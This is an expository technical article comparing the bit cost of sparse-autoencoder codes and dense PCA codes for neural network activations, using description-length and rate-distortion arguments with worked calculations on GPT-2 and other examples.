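# Do sparse codes describe neural network activations in fewer bits than dense codes?

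## What are sparse and dense decompositions, and why compare them in bits?

A neural network processes its input in layers. A language model's input is split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and a vision model's input is split into small patches of an image. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called an *activation*, for each token or patch. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 that is still used in much of this research, has activations of 768 numbers, so each activation is a point in 768-dimensional space.

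The individual numbers in an activation are seldom interpretable on their own. Researchers therefore rewrite the activation as a sum of directions, each multiplied by a coefficient, and look for directions that are easier to interpret than the original coordinates. A *dense code* has a fixed set of directions and gives each one a coefficient for every token. A *sparse code* has a much larger dictionary of directions but uses only a few for any one token, and which ones it uses changes from token to token. Comparisons usually give the two codes the same number of coefficients, which is convenient but favors the sparse code, because it also has to specify which directions it used. Measuring both codes in bits counts that information along with the coefficients.

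### Principal components

The standard way to build a dense code is principal component analysis (PCA). It finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on for every dimension. Keeping all 768 components only rotates the space. Keeping the first 64 reduces each activation to 64 numbers, and the reconstruction loses whatever lay along the other 704 directions. This is a *low-rank code*, and no other fixed set of 64 directions gives a lower squared error. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about autoencoders, which are networks that recode an input and then rebuild it. If both halves are linear, PCA gives the smallest reconstruction error.

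The *residual* is the activation minus its reconstruction. The usual measure of the residual's size is the *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU), which is its average squared length divided by the variance of the activations. The FVU is 0 for perfect reconstruction and 1 for a code that always returns the average activation.

FVU weights each direction by its variance, so a code can have a low FVU and still reconstruct low-variance directions poorly. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied language models in which a few enormous values put most of the variance along the first principal component. In Qwen-2.5-7B, that component holds 99.9% of the variance. Their sparse codes for this model had an FVU of 0.04% but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component. A dense code that stored only the coefficient along it would have an FVU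 of about 0.1% (own calculation).

### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

PCA cannot return more directions than the space has dimensions. But a language model presumably has to keep track of far more than 768 things, and its individual neurons often respond to several unrelated ones. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposed an explanation called the *superposition hypothesis*, which became a premise of much later work. It holds that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions, only a few of which are active at once. A feature is roughly a property of the input, such as the text being in French, though Elhage and colleagues admit that a satisfactory definition is hard to give.

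A space of n dimensions holds only n directions at exact right angles, but if the angles may be slightly off, the number of directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore represent more features than it has dimensions, but features whose directions overlap interfere, so when one is active, the others appear faintly active too. This noise stays small when features are rare, and a nonlinear step can filter much of it out. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three, much as PCA would. When features were absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

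*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through an even smaller case that can be checked by hand. Two on/off features lie on a single line, pointing in opposite directions, so the stored number is the first feature minus the second. A positive number means the first feature is on, and a negative number means the second is on. The scheme fails only when both are on, because they cancel. If each is independently on for 1% of tokens, both are on for one token in 10,000. A linear readout of the same number never explains more than half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are. PCA would return only one direction here, even though there are two features.

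This limit led researchers to sparse dictionaries. If an activation is a sum of a few directions from a list longer than the number of dimensions, they can try to learn the list from a large sample of activations. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, using a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network with two parts.

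The encoder turns the activation x into a long list z of numbers called *latents*. A common form is z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c), where E is a learned matrix, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ = Dz + b. Each column of D is one dictionary direction, and the matching latent is its coefficient. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to reduce the reconstruction loss, which is the squared distance between x and x̂.

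An unconstrained network with more latents than dimensions could copy its input, so training also needs a sparsity constraint. Cunningham and colleagues added a penalty on the sum of the latents' sizes, which pushes most of them to zero. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced the penalty with TopK, a rule that keeps only the k largest latents for each activation. The average number of non-zero latents per activation is called *L0*. One widely used set of SAEs for GPT-2 has 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65, so about one latent in 385 is active on a typical token.

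### Bits, entropy and the two-part code

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If one answer is more likely than the other, the answer carries less information on average. An efficient code gives short codewords to common messages and long ones to rare messages. A message with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is optimal to within one bit, as restated in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026). The average length over all possible messages is the *entropy*, H = −Σ p log₂ p.

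If a latent is on for 1% of tokens, encoding "on" takes 6.64 bits and encoding "off" takes about 0.0145 bits. The average is 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145, or about 0.08 bits per token. A single token can't be sent in a fraction of a bit, but a code that encodes long runs of tokens together gets close to this average. A thousand tokens then need about 81 bits, compared with 1,000 bits for a plain list of on/off flags.

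The receiver also has to know what "on" refers to. A *two-part code* provides this by sending the codebook once and then describing each item in terms of it. Grünwald explains the idea in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* with curves fitted to data points. A high-degree polynomial takes more bits to state than a straight line but leaves smaller errors to send afterwards, and the best description minimises the total number of bits. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) applied this scheme to SAEs, with the decoder as the codebook and the latents as the message for each token.

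For the latent in the example, the codebook is one direction of 768 numbers. At 8 bits a number, that is 6,144 bits, or 0.006 bits per token over a million tokens. The on/off message adds 0.08 bits per token. If the latent's strength matters too, sending it at 8 bits on the 1% of tokens where the latent is active adds another 0.08, for a total of about 0.17. Sending a plain 8-bit value for every token would take almost fifty times as many bits (own calculation). A sparse code can therefore use fewer bits than a dense one, provided the activations contain quantities that are absent most of the time.

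Both kinds of code are normally *lossy*, meaning that they send an approximation of the activations. *Distortion* is the error allowed in that approximation, usually the mean squared error. Allowing more distortion saves bits, so a bit count means little unless the distortion is also given. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) sets up this framework for SAEs, trading off the bits needed to send the latents against the reconstruction error. It uses the number of active latents as a natural proxy for the number of bits.

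### Equal L0 is not equal cost

That substitution is common, and it leads to errors in comparisons with PCA. Suppose a dense code keeps 64 principal components and a sparse code has 64 active latents out of 25,000. Both send 64 numbers. The dense code uses the same components for every token, so each number's position identifies its component. The active latents vary by token, so the sparse code must also send the *support*, the list of which 64 latents are active.

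*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) calculates the bits an SAE needs to list its active latents by taking the logarithm of the number of possible lists. Listing 64 active latents out of 25,000 takes about 639 bits, or ten bits per active latent. The 64 coefficients take another 512 bits, at 8 bits each. A comparison at equal L0 therefore omits more than half of the SAE's message, and a dense code could use the same 639 bits to send about 80 more coefficients (own calculation). The full bit formula, covered in the next section, also includes the codebook and the residual.

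L0 hides differences between sparse codes as well. The following dictionaries all have an L0 of 1, yet the cost of saying which latents are on differs sevenfold (own calculation, with latents that switch on independently):

| Latents in the dictionary | Share of tokens on which each is on | L0 | Bits per token for on/off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 8.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 14.7 |

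Gao and colleagues make the related point that comparing reconstruction error across dictionary sizes in their own scaling curves is unfair, because a wider dictionary gives the latents a looser information bottleneck.

Lowering L0 can even increase the number of bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider two on/off features, A and B. An SAE could have one latent for each feature, or three latents that are never on together: one for A alone, one for B alone, and one for both. The reconstruction is the same, but the version with three latents always has the lower L0, because a token with both features needs one latent instead of two. Suppose A and B each occur on 10% of tokens, independently. L0 then falls from 0.20 to 0.19, while the description length rises from 0.938 to 0.954 bits per token (own calculation, summing the latents' entropies, as they do). The difference is tiny, but training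 that rewards low L0 pushes towards the longer code.

Their GPT-2 example takes this to the extreme. They estimate the number of bits per token as L0 × (7 + log₂ of the dictionary size), with 7 bits for each coefficient. This gives 1,405 bits for the SAE with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65. They compare this with a dictionary that has one entry for every activation that any 128-token text could produce, so its L0 is 1. They report 13,993 bits for this dictionary, but the formula gives about 2,006 (own calculation). Multiplying 7 by the logarithm, instead of adding them, produces the reported figure. With the corrected figure, the sparsest code is still longer than the SAE's, but by a much smaller margin.

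In the same example, sending all 768 numbers at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits, nearly four times as many as the SAE. But the SAE leaves 7% of the variance unexplained, while the dense code leaves essentially none. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge this and call the comparison slightly unfair, which seems like an understatement. A dense code that was also allowed to lose 7% could drop components and round the rest more coarsely, and we can't tell from the example how short it would then be. A fair comparison has to count the bits that specify which latents are active and hold both codes to the same error.

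Researchers hope that an SAE's dictionary contains the parts from which the network builds its activations. A lower error than PCA at the same number of coefficients is not enough to show this. Delisle and Tan found that SAEs with 64 active latents left less error than 64 principal components did. Their dictionaries had four latents per dimension, so for GPT-2 the SAE chose its 64 from 3,072. Identifying the chosen latents takes about 444 bits per token (own calculation), which PCA doesn't need because it uses the same components for every token. Some of the improvement may come from sparse structure in the activations, but some must come from the freedom to pick a new set of directions for every token, which would lower the error even on data with no sparse structure.

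Gao and colleagues note in a footnote that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent could reconstruct every activation perfectly, by having an entry everywhere in the space, but would be completely uninteresting. No dictionary could beat its L0 of 1 and FVU of 0. Yet describing an activation with it would take an unlimited number of bits, because the description must identify which of infinitely many entries is active.

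A bit count accounts for this freedom. Grünwald observes that any regularity in data allows a shorter description of the data. If a sparse code is shorter than the best dense code at the same distortion, counting the bits for the support, the codebook and the errors, then the activations have some regularity that the sparse code exploits and the dense code does not. Showing that this regularity is superposition would require a further argument.

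## How many bits does a sparse code cost?

Ayonrinde and colleagues apply a two-part code to SAEs, in which the sender transmits the decoder once and the latents for every token. The receiver doesn't need the encoder, so the encoder's weights add no bits.

The decoder's share per token shrinks as the number of tokens grows, and Ayonrinde and colleagues drop it for large datasets. That leaves the message for each token, for which they give the upper bound behind their GPT-2 figures:

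L0 × (B + log₂ D)

Here D is the number of latents in the dictionary and B is the number of bits for each coefficient.

In the GPT-2 example, B is 7 because the latents are never negative, so an 8-bit number doesn't need its sign bit. Of the 1,405 bits per token, about 950 identify which 65 of the 25,000 latents are active, at 14.6 bits per active latent, and the other 455 store the coefficients.

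### The order of the list is free

The bound counts the bits needed to identify the latents one at a time, in a particular order. The order is unnecessary because the receiver only adds up the corresponding directions. There are 65! ways to order 65 latents, so the bound includes log₂ 65!, or about 302 bits, to specify one of them.

As in the earlier example with 64 latents, the exact number of bits needed to identify the active latents is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible sets. For 65 latents out of 25,000, log₂ C(25000, 65) is about 647 bits. Adding the 455 bits for the coefficients gives about 1,102 bits per token, roughly a fifth less than the published 1,405 (own calculation).

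A simple code gets close to this. The sender sorts the active latents by their index in the dictionary and transmits the gaps between indices, with the coefficients in the same order. The average gap is about 385, and a good code uses about 10 bits per gap, compared with 14.6 for sending each index separately (own calculation). Nardini, Rizzo and colleagues (2026) use this method in *Compact and Efficient Indexes for Learned Sparse Retrieval* for search engines that describe each document by weights on a few terms from a large vocabulary. They also renumber the vocabulary so that terms that tend to occur together get nearby numbers, which makes the gaps smaller. Together with coarser weights, this cut one search system's memory by 41% without slowing it down. The same renumbering should help an SAE whose latents tend to be active together, though the paper's vectors represent documents, not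 network activations.

L0 is an average. In many SAEs the number of active latents varies from token to token, so the sender has to transmit that number too. If the latents switch on independently, this adds about five bits per token to the GPT-2 example (own calculation). A TopK SAE doesn't need these extra bits because its number of active latents is fixed.

*Structuring Sparsity* uses the exact count as the first of four terms. With k active latents and N tokens, its formula for an ordinary SAE is:

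bits per token = log₂ C(D, k) + coefficients + residual + dictionary / N

The support is the largest term, according to the paper. In the GPT-2 example, it takes 647 bits and the coefficients take 455. The residual term counts the bits needed to encode whatever the latents miss beyond the allowed distortion. Both GPT-2 totals, 1,405 and 1,102 bits, leave this term out, so they cover only a reconstruction with an FVU of 7%.

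### The dictionary with an entry for everything

For the dictionary with one entry for every activation that a 128-token text could produce, Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits, but their formula gives about 2,006. When a reader asked about the figure online, one of them confirmed that they had multiplied by the 7 bits of a coefficient and acknowledged that this case might not need a coefficient. Without one, only the index remains, which takes 128 × log₂ 50,257, or about 1,999 bits, because GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. This is still more than 1,405, as the same coauthor pointed out, but it is less than twice the exact count for the SAE.

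The 1,999 bits encode the text itself, at 15.6 bits per token. A receiver with a copy of GPT-2 could run it on that text and recompute all 128 activations exactly, so this description uses 15.6 bits per activation (own calculation). SAEs and dense codes all need far more bits, so comparing them does not find the shortest possible description. The comparison is informative because both kinds of code have to rebuild the activation by adding up directions from a fixed list.

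### What the dictionary adds

For the GPT-2 SAE, the decoder has 25,000 directions of 768 numbers each. At 16 bits per number, that is about 307 million bits. Its share of the description length depends on how many tokens it serves (own calculation, with the exact support count):

| Tokens sent | Dictionary, bits per token | Total, bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 307 | 1,410 |
| 28 million | 11 | 1,113 |
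| 1 billion | 0.3 | 1,103 |

Spread over a million tokens, the dictionary adds about as many bits per token as the exact count saves, but over a billion it adds very few. Ayonrinde and colleagues are right that this addition vanishes for large datasets, but a comparison on a small sample needs to include it. Otherwise, a very wide SAE could store much of the sample in its decoder, and only the bits for the indices would be counted.

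Many bit counts leave out the dictionary. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) measures how concise an SAE's explanation is by the bits needed for the latents. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* treats the SAE's parameters as shared infrastructure and doesn't count them. *LLM Inference in a Flash!* (2026) applies sparse codes to a language model's KV cache, which stores information about earlier tokens. It reports a fourfold reduction with 16 active dictionary entries per token, not counting the dictionary's size. Leaving out the dictionary is reasonable there because the figure measures how much changing data the hardware must load at each step, but a fair count of total bits would have to include it.

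A bit count that leaves out the dictionary understates how many bits a wider dictionary adds. Doubling the GPT-2 dictionary to 50,000 latents adds only about 65 bits to each token's message, one for each active latent, but it also adds 307 million bits to the dictionary itself (own calculation).

The dictionary can also be made smaller by giving each direction only a few non-zero entries. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs this way, with the entries at random positions fixed before training. The receiver can regenerate the positions from a random seed, so only the values need to be sent. For Pythia-70M, a small language model with activations of 512 numbers, using seven non-zero entries per direction shrank the stored SAE from 16,402 to 242 KiB. Part of that reduction comes from using the same weights for the encoder and the decoder, which doesn't reduce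 what must be sent. Counting only decoder values, at 16 bits each and spread across a million tokens, the dictionary's share falls from about 34 bits per token to 0.5 (own calculation).

With the smaller dictionary, the length of the residual relative to the activation rose from 0.342 to 0.541, so its squared length grew about 2.5-fold, leaving a much larger error to correct. The smaller dictionary saves 33 bits per token on a dataset of a million tokens, but almost nothing per token on a billion. Smaller dictionaries are useful for storing SAEs, but they are unlikely to change a comparison made on a large dataset.

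Another approach is to penalise each direction during training. Zhao, Tang and Li (2026), in *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning*, minimise the sum of the squared error, the size of the coefficients, and a penalty for each direction based on its largest coefficient anywhere in the data. These terms correspond roughly to the residual, the message and the codebook. On patches of photographs, their method used 19 directions and had a slightly lower error than an SAE that used 61. The patches have only 64 pixels each, so it is unclear whether a language model's activations would give a similar result.

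### Coding each latent by its own statistics

Both counts of the support so far treat every latent as equally likely to be active. In practice some latents are active far more often than others, so Ayonrinde and colleagues have a second, more accurate version of the description length. They round each latent's value to a limited number of levels, measure how often each level occurs, and add up the entropies:

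H = −Σᵢ Σₐ pᵢ(a) log₂ pᵢ(a)

Here pᵢ(a) is the share of tokens on which latent i takes the rounded value a, including a = 0. The entropy of a latent that is active on a share p of tokens is the on/off entropy h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) plus p times the entropy of the latent's value when it is active.

*BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) derives the same split for a different kind of sparse data, the intermediate values that a language model stores during training. Most of these values are exactly zero in the models studied. The paper also drops the redundant sign bit, so an 8-bit value takes 7 bits. It shows that the formula gives an upper bound on the entropy if all non-zero values are treated as equally likely and their positions as independent, because any pattern in the values or positions can only reduce the entropy.

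Their storage format shows how far a practical code can be from the ideal. It uses a mask with one bit per position to mark the non-zero values. When half the values are zero, the mask is almost optimal. When 90% are zero, the format compresses 8-bit data 4.7-fold, while the entropy would allow 6.8-fold. SAE latents are much sparser than that, and a mask would be hopeless for them, as the following costs for the GPT-2 support show (own calculation):

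| How the sender transmits the support | Bits per token |
|---|---|
| Mask with one bit for each of the 25,000 latents | 25,000 |
| 65 indices of 16 bits | 1,040 |
| 65 indices of log₂ 25,000 bits | 950 |
| On/off entropy, all latents equally common | 652 |
| Exact count of sets, number of active latents known | 647 |
| On/off entropy, if 250 latents supply half of all activity | 497 |

The last row uses an invented distribution, but it shows how many bits uneven frequencies can save. Published bit counts for the same SAE with the same latents could easily differ by a factor of two depending on the code used for the support. The 1,102-bit figure is a better estimate than 1,405, but it is still an upper bound on the number of bits needed to encode the latents.

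### Choosing an SAE by its description length

Ayonrinde and colleagues turn the entropy formula into a procedure for choosing between SAEs:

1. Set the largest acceptable loss. This can be the reconstruction error or the patched loss, which is the model's prediction loss after the reconstruction replaces its activation.
2. Train a set of SAEs, with different widths and sparsities, that all stay within that limit.
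3. Round the latents more and more coarsely until the loss exceeds the limit. This gives the precision that the coefficients need.
4. Calculate each SAE's description length by adding up the entropies of its rounded latents.
5. Choose the SAE with the shortest description.

The first step holds every SAE to the same error, and the third prevents anyone from setting the precision by convention. The GPT-2 example skips both steps and uses 7 bits per coefficient without a test of whether fewer would be enough. Each bit of precision adds 65 bits per token, so 5-bit coefficients would reduce the SAE's total from 1,102 bits to about 972 (own calculation). They would also increase the error, by an amount nobody has measured for this example.

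They tried the full procedure on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They trained SAEs of many widths to a mean squared error of 0.0150 and found that about 5 bits per non-zero coefficient were enough. The rounding changed the error by about 0.0001, roughly as much as the error already varied among the SAEs.

The results fell into three regimes. Narrow SAEs with a high L0 had long descriptions, and the length grew in proportion to L0, which suggests that the coefficients took up most of the bits. Their dictionary entries looked like small fragments of digits or, in the densest cases, like principal components. Very wide SAEs with a low L0 also had long descriptions, because specifying which latents were active took many bits. Their entries looked like whole digits from the dataset. The shortest description came at a width and L0 between these extremes, where the entries looked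 like pen strokes that could each be part of several digits.

This is the clearest evidence that minimising bits can select a different, and arguably better, SAE than minimising L0, which would have favoured the memorised digits. But the SAEs were trained on images rather than on a network's activations, and the judgement that strokes are the meaningful parts is based on looking at them. The experiment also compares SAEs only with one another. The densest SAEs had entries resembling principal components, but they are not the best dense codes at the same error, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the SAE that learned strokes would use fewer bits than the best dense code.

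### When fewer active latents cost more bits

We can calculate the trade-off behind the MNIST regimes exactly using the earlier example of features A and B. The example is a small case of *feature splitting*, in which a larger SAE replaces one latent with several more specific ones. Suppose A is present on a fraction p of tokens, B on a fraction q, and both on a fraction r.

With one latent for each feature, L0 is p + q, and the on/off messages take h(p) + h(q) bits. With three latents, for A alone, B alone and both together, the shares are p − r, q − r and r, which add up to an L0 of p + q − r. Splitting therefore lowers L0 if the two features ever occur together.

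The description length of the split version is h(p − r) + h(q − r) + h(r), which can be higher or lower than h(p) + h(q). The result depends on how often the features coincide. If each feature is present on 10% of tokens, the figures are (own calculation):

| Tokens with both features | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
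| 2% | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.938 | 0.946 |
| 3% | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.938 | 0.859 |

Splitting starts to save bits when the two features occur together on about 2.5% of tokens, 2.5 times the rate expected by chance. Ayonrinde and colleagues conclude that a dictionary should include a combination of features only if they are sufficiently correlated. For example, a dictionary would need a latent for "black cat" only if "black" and "cat" occurred together much more often than expected from their separate frequencies.

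The extra direction must also be stored. At 16 bits per number it takes 12,288 bits, or 0.012 bits per token over a million tokens, which cancels the whole saving in the 3% row (own calculation). The savings are even smaller for rarer features, so the dictionary's size can determine whether splitting is worthwhile even when it is a small part of the total.

Adding the entropies of the three latents in the split version treats them as independent, but no two are ever active together. A code that used this fact would need the same number of bits for either dictionary, because both describe the same four possibilities: neither feature, A alone, B alone, or both. If the features are independent, that number is 0.938, the same as the total for the two-latent version. The extra 0.016 bits in the split version come from coding the latents separately. Ayonrinde and colleagues code them separately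 on purpose, because they want each latent to be understandable without reference to the others (a property they call *independent additivity*). Their preference between dictionaries therefore depends on that requirement as well as on compression.

Their second example relaxes the requirement a little. All birds are animals, so a latent for "bird" can be active only when the input is about an animal. An ordinary SAE might have one latent for birds and another for all other animals. If animals appear on 10% of tokens and birds on 5%, encoding whether each latent is active takes 2 × h(0.05), or 0.573 bits. A hierarchical code first encodes whether there is an animal and, only if there is, whether it is a bird. This takes h(0.1) + 0.1 × h(0.5), or 0.569 bits (own calculation).

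The hierarchical code is never longer, because it uses no bits to rule out a bird when there is no animal. But its L0 rises from 0.10 to 0.15 because a bird now activates two latents, so training for low L0 would select against it. The hierarchical code saves under 1% of the bits here, though the savings could add up in an SAE with many layers of categories. An ordinary SAE's bit count doesn't include these savings, so it may overstate how many bits a sparse code needs.

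### How stored formats charge for the support

Engineers usually round each index in a sparse code up to a convenient number of bits. *Lexico* (2024), a method for compressing the KV cache, uses a 16-bit index and an 8-bit value for each active entry. In *PUMA*, Attimonelli, De Bellis and colleagues (2026) use an SAE to compress the vectors that an image search system compares, and count 32 bits for each index and 32 for each value. *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations from Interactions* (2026) makes the same assumption for recommendation systems, but notes that the index would need fewer bytes in practice.

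This convention overstates the size of the sparse code, and it also sets the size of the dense code used for comparison. Attimonelli and colleagues compare k active latents with a PCA code of 2k coefficients, since they count each active latent as two 32-bit numbers. In one of their settings, 128 of 32,768 latents are active. Specifying which ones are active takes about 9.4 bits per active latent. With 32 bits for each value or coefficient, the whole sparse code would fit in the space of about 166 dense coefficients, but the PCA code has 256.

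At 8 bits per value, the result reverses. Each index still takes 9.4 bits, but a dense coefficient now takes only 8, so the sparse code takes as much space as about 278 dense coefficients (own calculation). The coarser the values, the more dense coefficients fit in the space of one active latent. Comparisons that store everything at 32 bits can therefore favor a sparse code, even though they use more bits than its indices need, because they don't show how large the indices become relative to the values once both codes are rounded sensibly.

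If a code is only moderately sparse, a mask can take fewer bits than a list of indices. *CoSpaDi* (2025), which compresses a language model's weights rather than its activations, keeps half of the possible coefficients. Storing each kept coefficient as a 16-bit value with a 16-bit index would take as many bits as storing all of the coefficients. A mask takes one bit per position, which is two bits per kept coefficient, and *CoSpaDi* offsets those two bits by shortening each kept coefficient from 16 bits to 14.

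How much a sparse code saves depends heavily on the size of the dense code it replaces. In *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents*, Wu and Zhu (2026) compressed the messages that two AI models exchange, which are grids of 1,026 positions with 512 numbers at each. They kept four active latents per position and used 16 bits for each latent's index and 16 for its value. This reduced a message from 2,052 KB to 16 KB, a 128-fold saving, while average accuracy on seven tasks fell only from 49.85% to 49.77%.

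But only 18 of the 1,026 positions carry meaningful content. Wu and Zhu point out that sending only those positions as ordinary 16-bit numbers, without a sparse code, would take 18 KB. That would be a 114-fold saving (own calculation) if the receiver could fill in the other positions, which Wu and Zhu did not test. They also did not test PCA or coarser rounding at the same message size, and they warn that the 128-fold figure doesn't measure an SAE's advantage over simpler codes. Most of the 128-fold saving may come from how wasteful the original format was.

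## How many bits does the best dense code cost?

The dense code in Ayonrinde and colleagues' GPT-2 example is wasteful too. It uses 5,376 bits per token, or 7 per coordinate, enough to distinguish 128 values. If those values evenly cover four standard deviations on either side of the mean, the rounding error is about 0.03% of the variance (own calculation). The SAE's error is 7% of the variance, more than 200 times as large.

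The 5,376-bit code also ignores correlations. If two coordinates tend to rise and fall together, the receiver could partly predict one from the other, so sending both in full takes more bits than necessary. However, the coordinates can be negative, unlike SAE latents, and an eighth bit per coordinate for the sign would raise the total to 6,144 bits.

### Allowing the same error

Suppose a number varies from token to token with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution of variance σ². The fewest bits that keep the mean squared error down to D are

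R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D)

as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Evaluating R(D). Lossy Source-Channel separation* proves. If D is as large as σ², the answer is zero bits, because the receiver can use the average every time. Each extra bit doubles the number of values the sender can distinguish, which halves the typical error and divides the squared error by four.

At an error of 7% of the variance, the formula gives ½ log₂(1/0.07), or 1.92 bits per coordinate, which is 1,473 bits per token for 768 coordinates (own calculation). Matching the SAE's error removes almost three quarters of the 5,376 bits, before the code uses correlations or differences in variance between coordinates.

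### Giving each component its own number of bits

PCA reduces the number of bits further. Rotating the activations to their principal components removes the correlations between coordinates and makes their variances as unequal as any rotation can. The rotation preserves squared lengths, so an error is the same size in the rotated coordinates as in the original ones.

Unequal variances help because the sender can divide the bits unequally. A component with variance λ has an error of λ × 2^(−2b) after b bits, so each additional bit removes three quarters of its remaining error. The next bit therefore reduces the total error most if it goes to the component with the largest remaining error. If the sender assigns every bit this way, all components that receive bits end up with the same error, θ. Components with variance below θ receive none.

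This procedure is *reverse water-filling*, and θ is the water level. For components with variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the bits and the total error are:

bits per token = Σ ½ log₂(λᵢ/θ), summed over the components with λᵢ > θ

total error = Σ min(λᵢ, θ), summed over all components

To hit a target error, the sender raises or lowers θ until the second sum matches it. Here is an example with three components and θ = 1 (own calculation):

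| Component | Variance | Bits | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total | 20.5 | 3 | 2.5 |

With three bits, the best dense code leaves 12% of the variance unexplained. Splitting those bits equally, one per component, would leave errors of 4, 1 and 0.125, or 25% of the variance. An equal split would need about 4.6 bits in total to reach 12%.

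The third component shows how a low-rank code fits in. Dropping a component means giving it zero bits, so choosing how many components to keep and how precisely to send them is a single decision. *SPECTRA* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for a language model's KV cache. In the cache's original coordinates, no channel stood out as more important than the others. After a rotation based on the cache's own statistics, the top 25% of channels held 96% of the energy (the sum of squares) of the keys, which are the vectors that the model's attention compares. At an average of one bit per channel, giving more bits to the more important channels, instead of the same number to each, reduced the error in the attention output by a median factor of 1.6, and by as much as 5.5 in some layers.

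The size of the gain depends on the *spectrum*, the list of variances along the components. *TACT-KV* (2026), which compresses the KV caches of medical vision-language models, derives a formula for the gain. A flat spectrum, with equal variance in every direction, gives no gain. The measured gain was within about 30% of the predicted one in three of six tests. Two tests fell outside that range at low bit rates, where the formula's assumptions are weakest.

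A plain low-rank code uses only part of this procedure. It sends the last component it keeps as precisely as the first, even when the error from the dropped components is much larger than any rounding error.

### Why Gaussian data are the hardest to compress

The activations of a real network are not exactly Gaussian, but assuming they are can only overestimate the number of bits needed. Among all data with the same covariance (the variances of the coordinates and the correlations between them), Gaussian data need the most bits to reach a given squared error. *Mismatched codebooks and the role of entropy-coding in lossy data compression* calls the one-dimensional version of this result a folk theorem. Asnani, Shomorony and colleagues (2013), in *Network Compression*, proved it for a more general problem, in which the coordinates can start out at different points in a communication network.

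Their proof takes a long block of tokens and replaces the individual activations with weighted sums over the whole block, using a rotation that gives no single token much weight. Each sum has the same covariance as the original activations and, by the central limit theorem, is close to Gaussian whatever their distribution. The sender can then use a code designed for Gaussian data, and the receiver can undo the rotation without changing the squared error. Any data can therefore be sent in about as many bits as Gaussian data with the same covariance.

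Whatever the distribution of the activations, some code therefore reaches the target error with no more bits than the water-filling sum. This upper bound is the *Gaussian bound*. It depends only on the spectrum and the allowed error, so you can calculate it from a sample of activations without training anything.

The lecture notes also limit how far below the ceiling a code can go. For a single coordinate,

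½ log₂(σ²/D) − G ≤ R(D) ≤ ½ log₂(σ²/D)

where G is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in bits, between the coordinate's distribution and a Gaussian with the same variance. It is zero for Gaussian data and grows as the data become less Gaussian. Gastpar and Sula (2024), in *Shannon Bounds for Quadratic Rate-Distortion Problems*, note that the two limits are therefore most useful for data that are close to Gaussian, where they nearly meet.

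Sparse data are far from Gaussian. Suppose a coordinate is zero on 99% of tokens and has a Gaussian value with variance 100 on the other 1%, so its overall variance is 1. At 7% error, the Gaussian bound is 1.92 bits per token. A code that first sends whether the coordinate is zero needs 0.081 bits for that and, on average, 0.019 bits for the value. The total is 0.10 bits, about a nineteenth of the bound (own calculation).

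A code designed from the covariance alone can't make this saving. *Information-Theoretic Foundations of Mismatched Decoding* (2020) considers a sender who uses a Gaussian codebook on non-Gaussian data. The data are easier to compress, but the codebook doesn't match them, and the two effects cancel exactly, so the sender needs as many bits as for Gaussian data.

If an SAE's total is below the Gaussian bound, its dictionary has captured some structure that the covariance misses. That structure could be sparse features, clusters of similar tokens, or activations that are much larger on some tokens than on others. If the total isn't below the bound, such structure may still exist. This particular SAE may not have found it, or may use too many bits for its coefficients.

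Dense codes can also get below the bound. A sender can round each principal component's coefficient and give the most common rounded values the shortest codewords, just as for SAE latents. If the coordinate in the example above were one of the principal components, nearly all of its rounded values would be zero, and a dense code would need few bits for it too. A sparse dictionary has an advantage when the rarely active directions don't line up with the principal components, and they can't all line up if there are more of them than dimensions. A sparse code that beats the bound may therefore still need more bits than the best dense code.

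### What a working code adds

The Gaussian bound assumes that the sender encodes long runs of tokens jointly. A simpler method rounds each coefficient to the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid and then compresses the resulting integers. *WaterSIC* (Lifar, Savkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method needs at most 0.255 bits per coordinate more than the bound.

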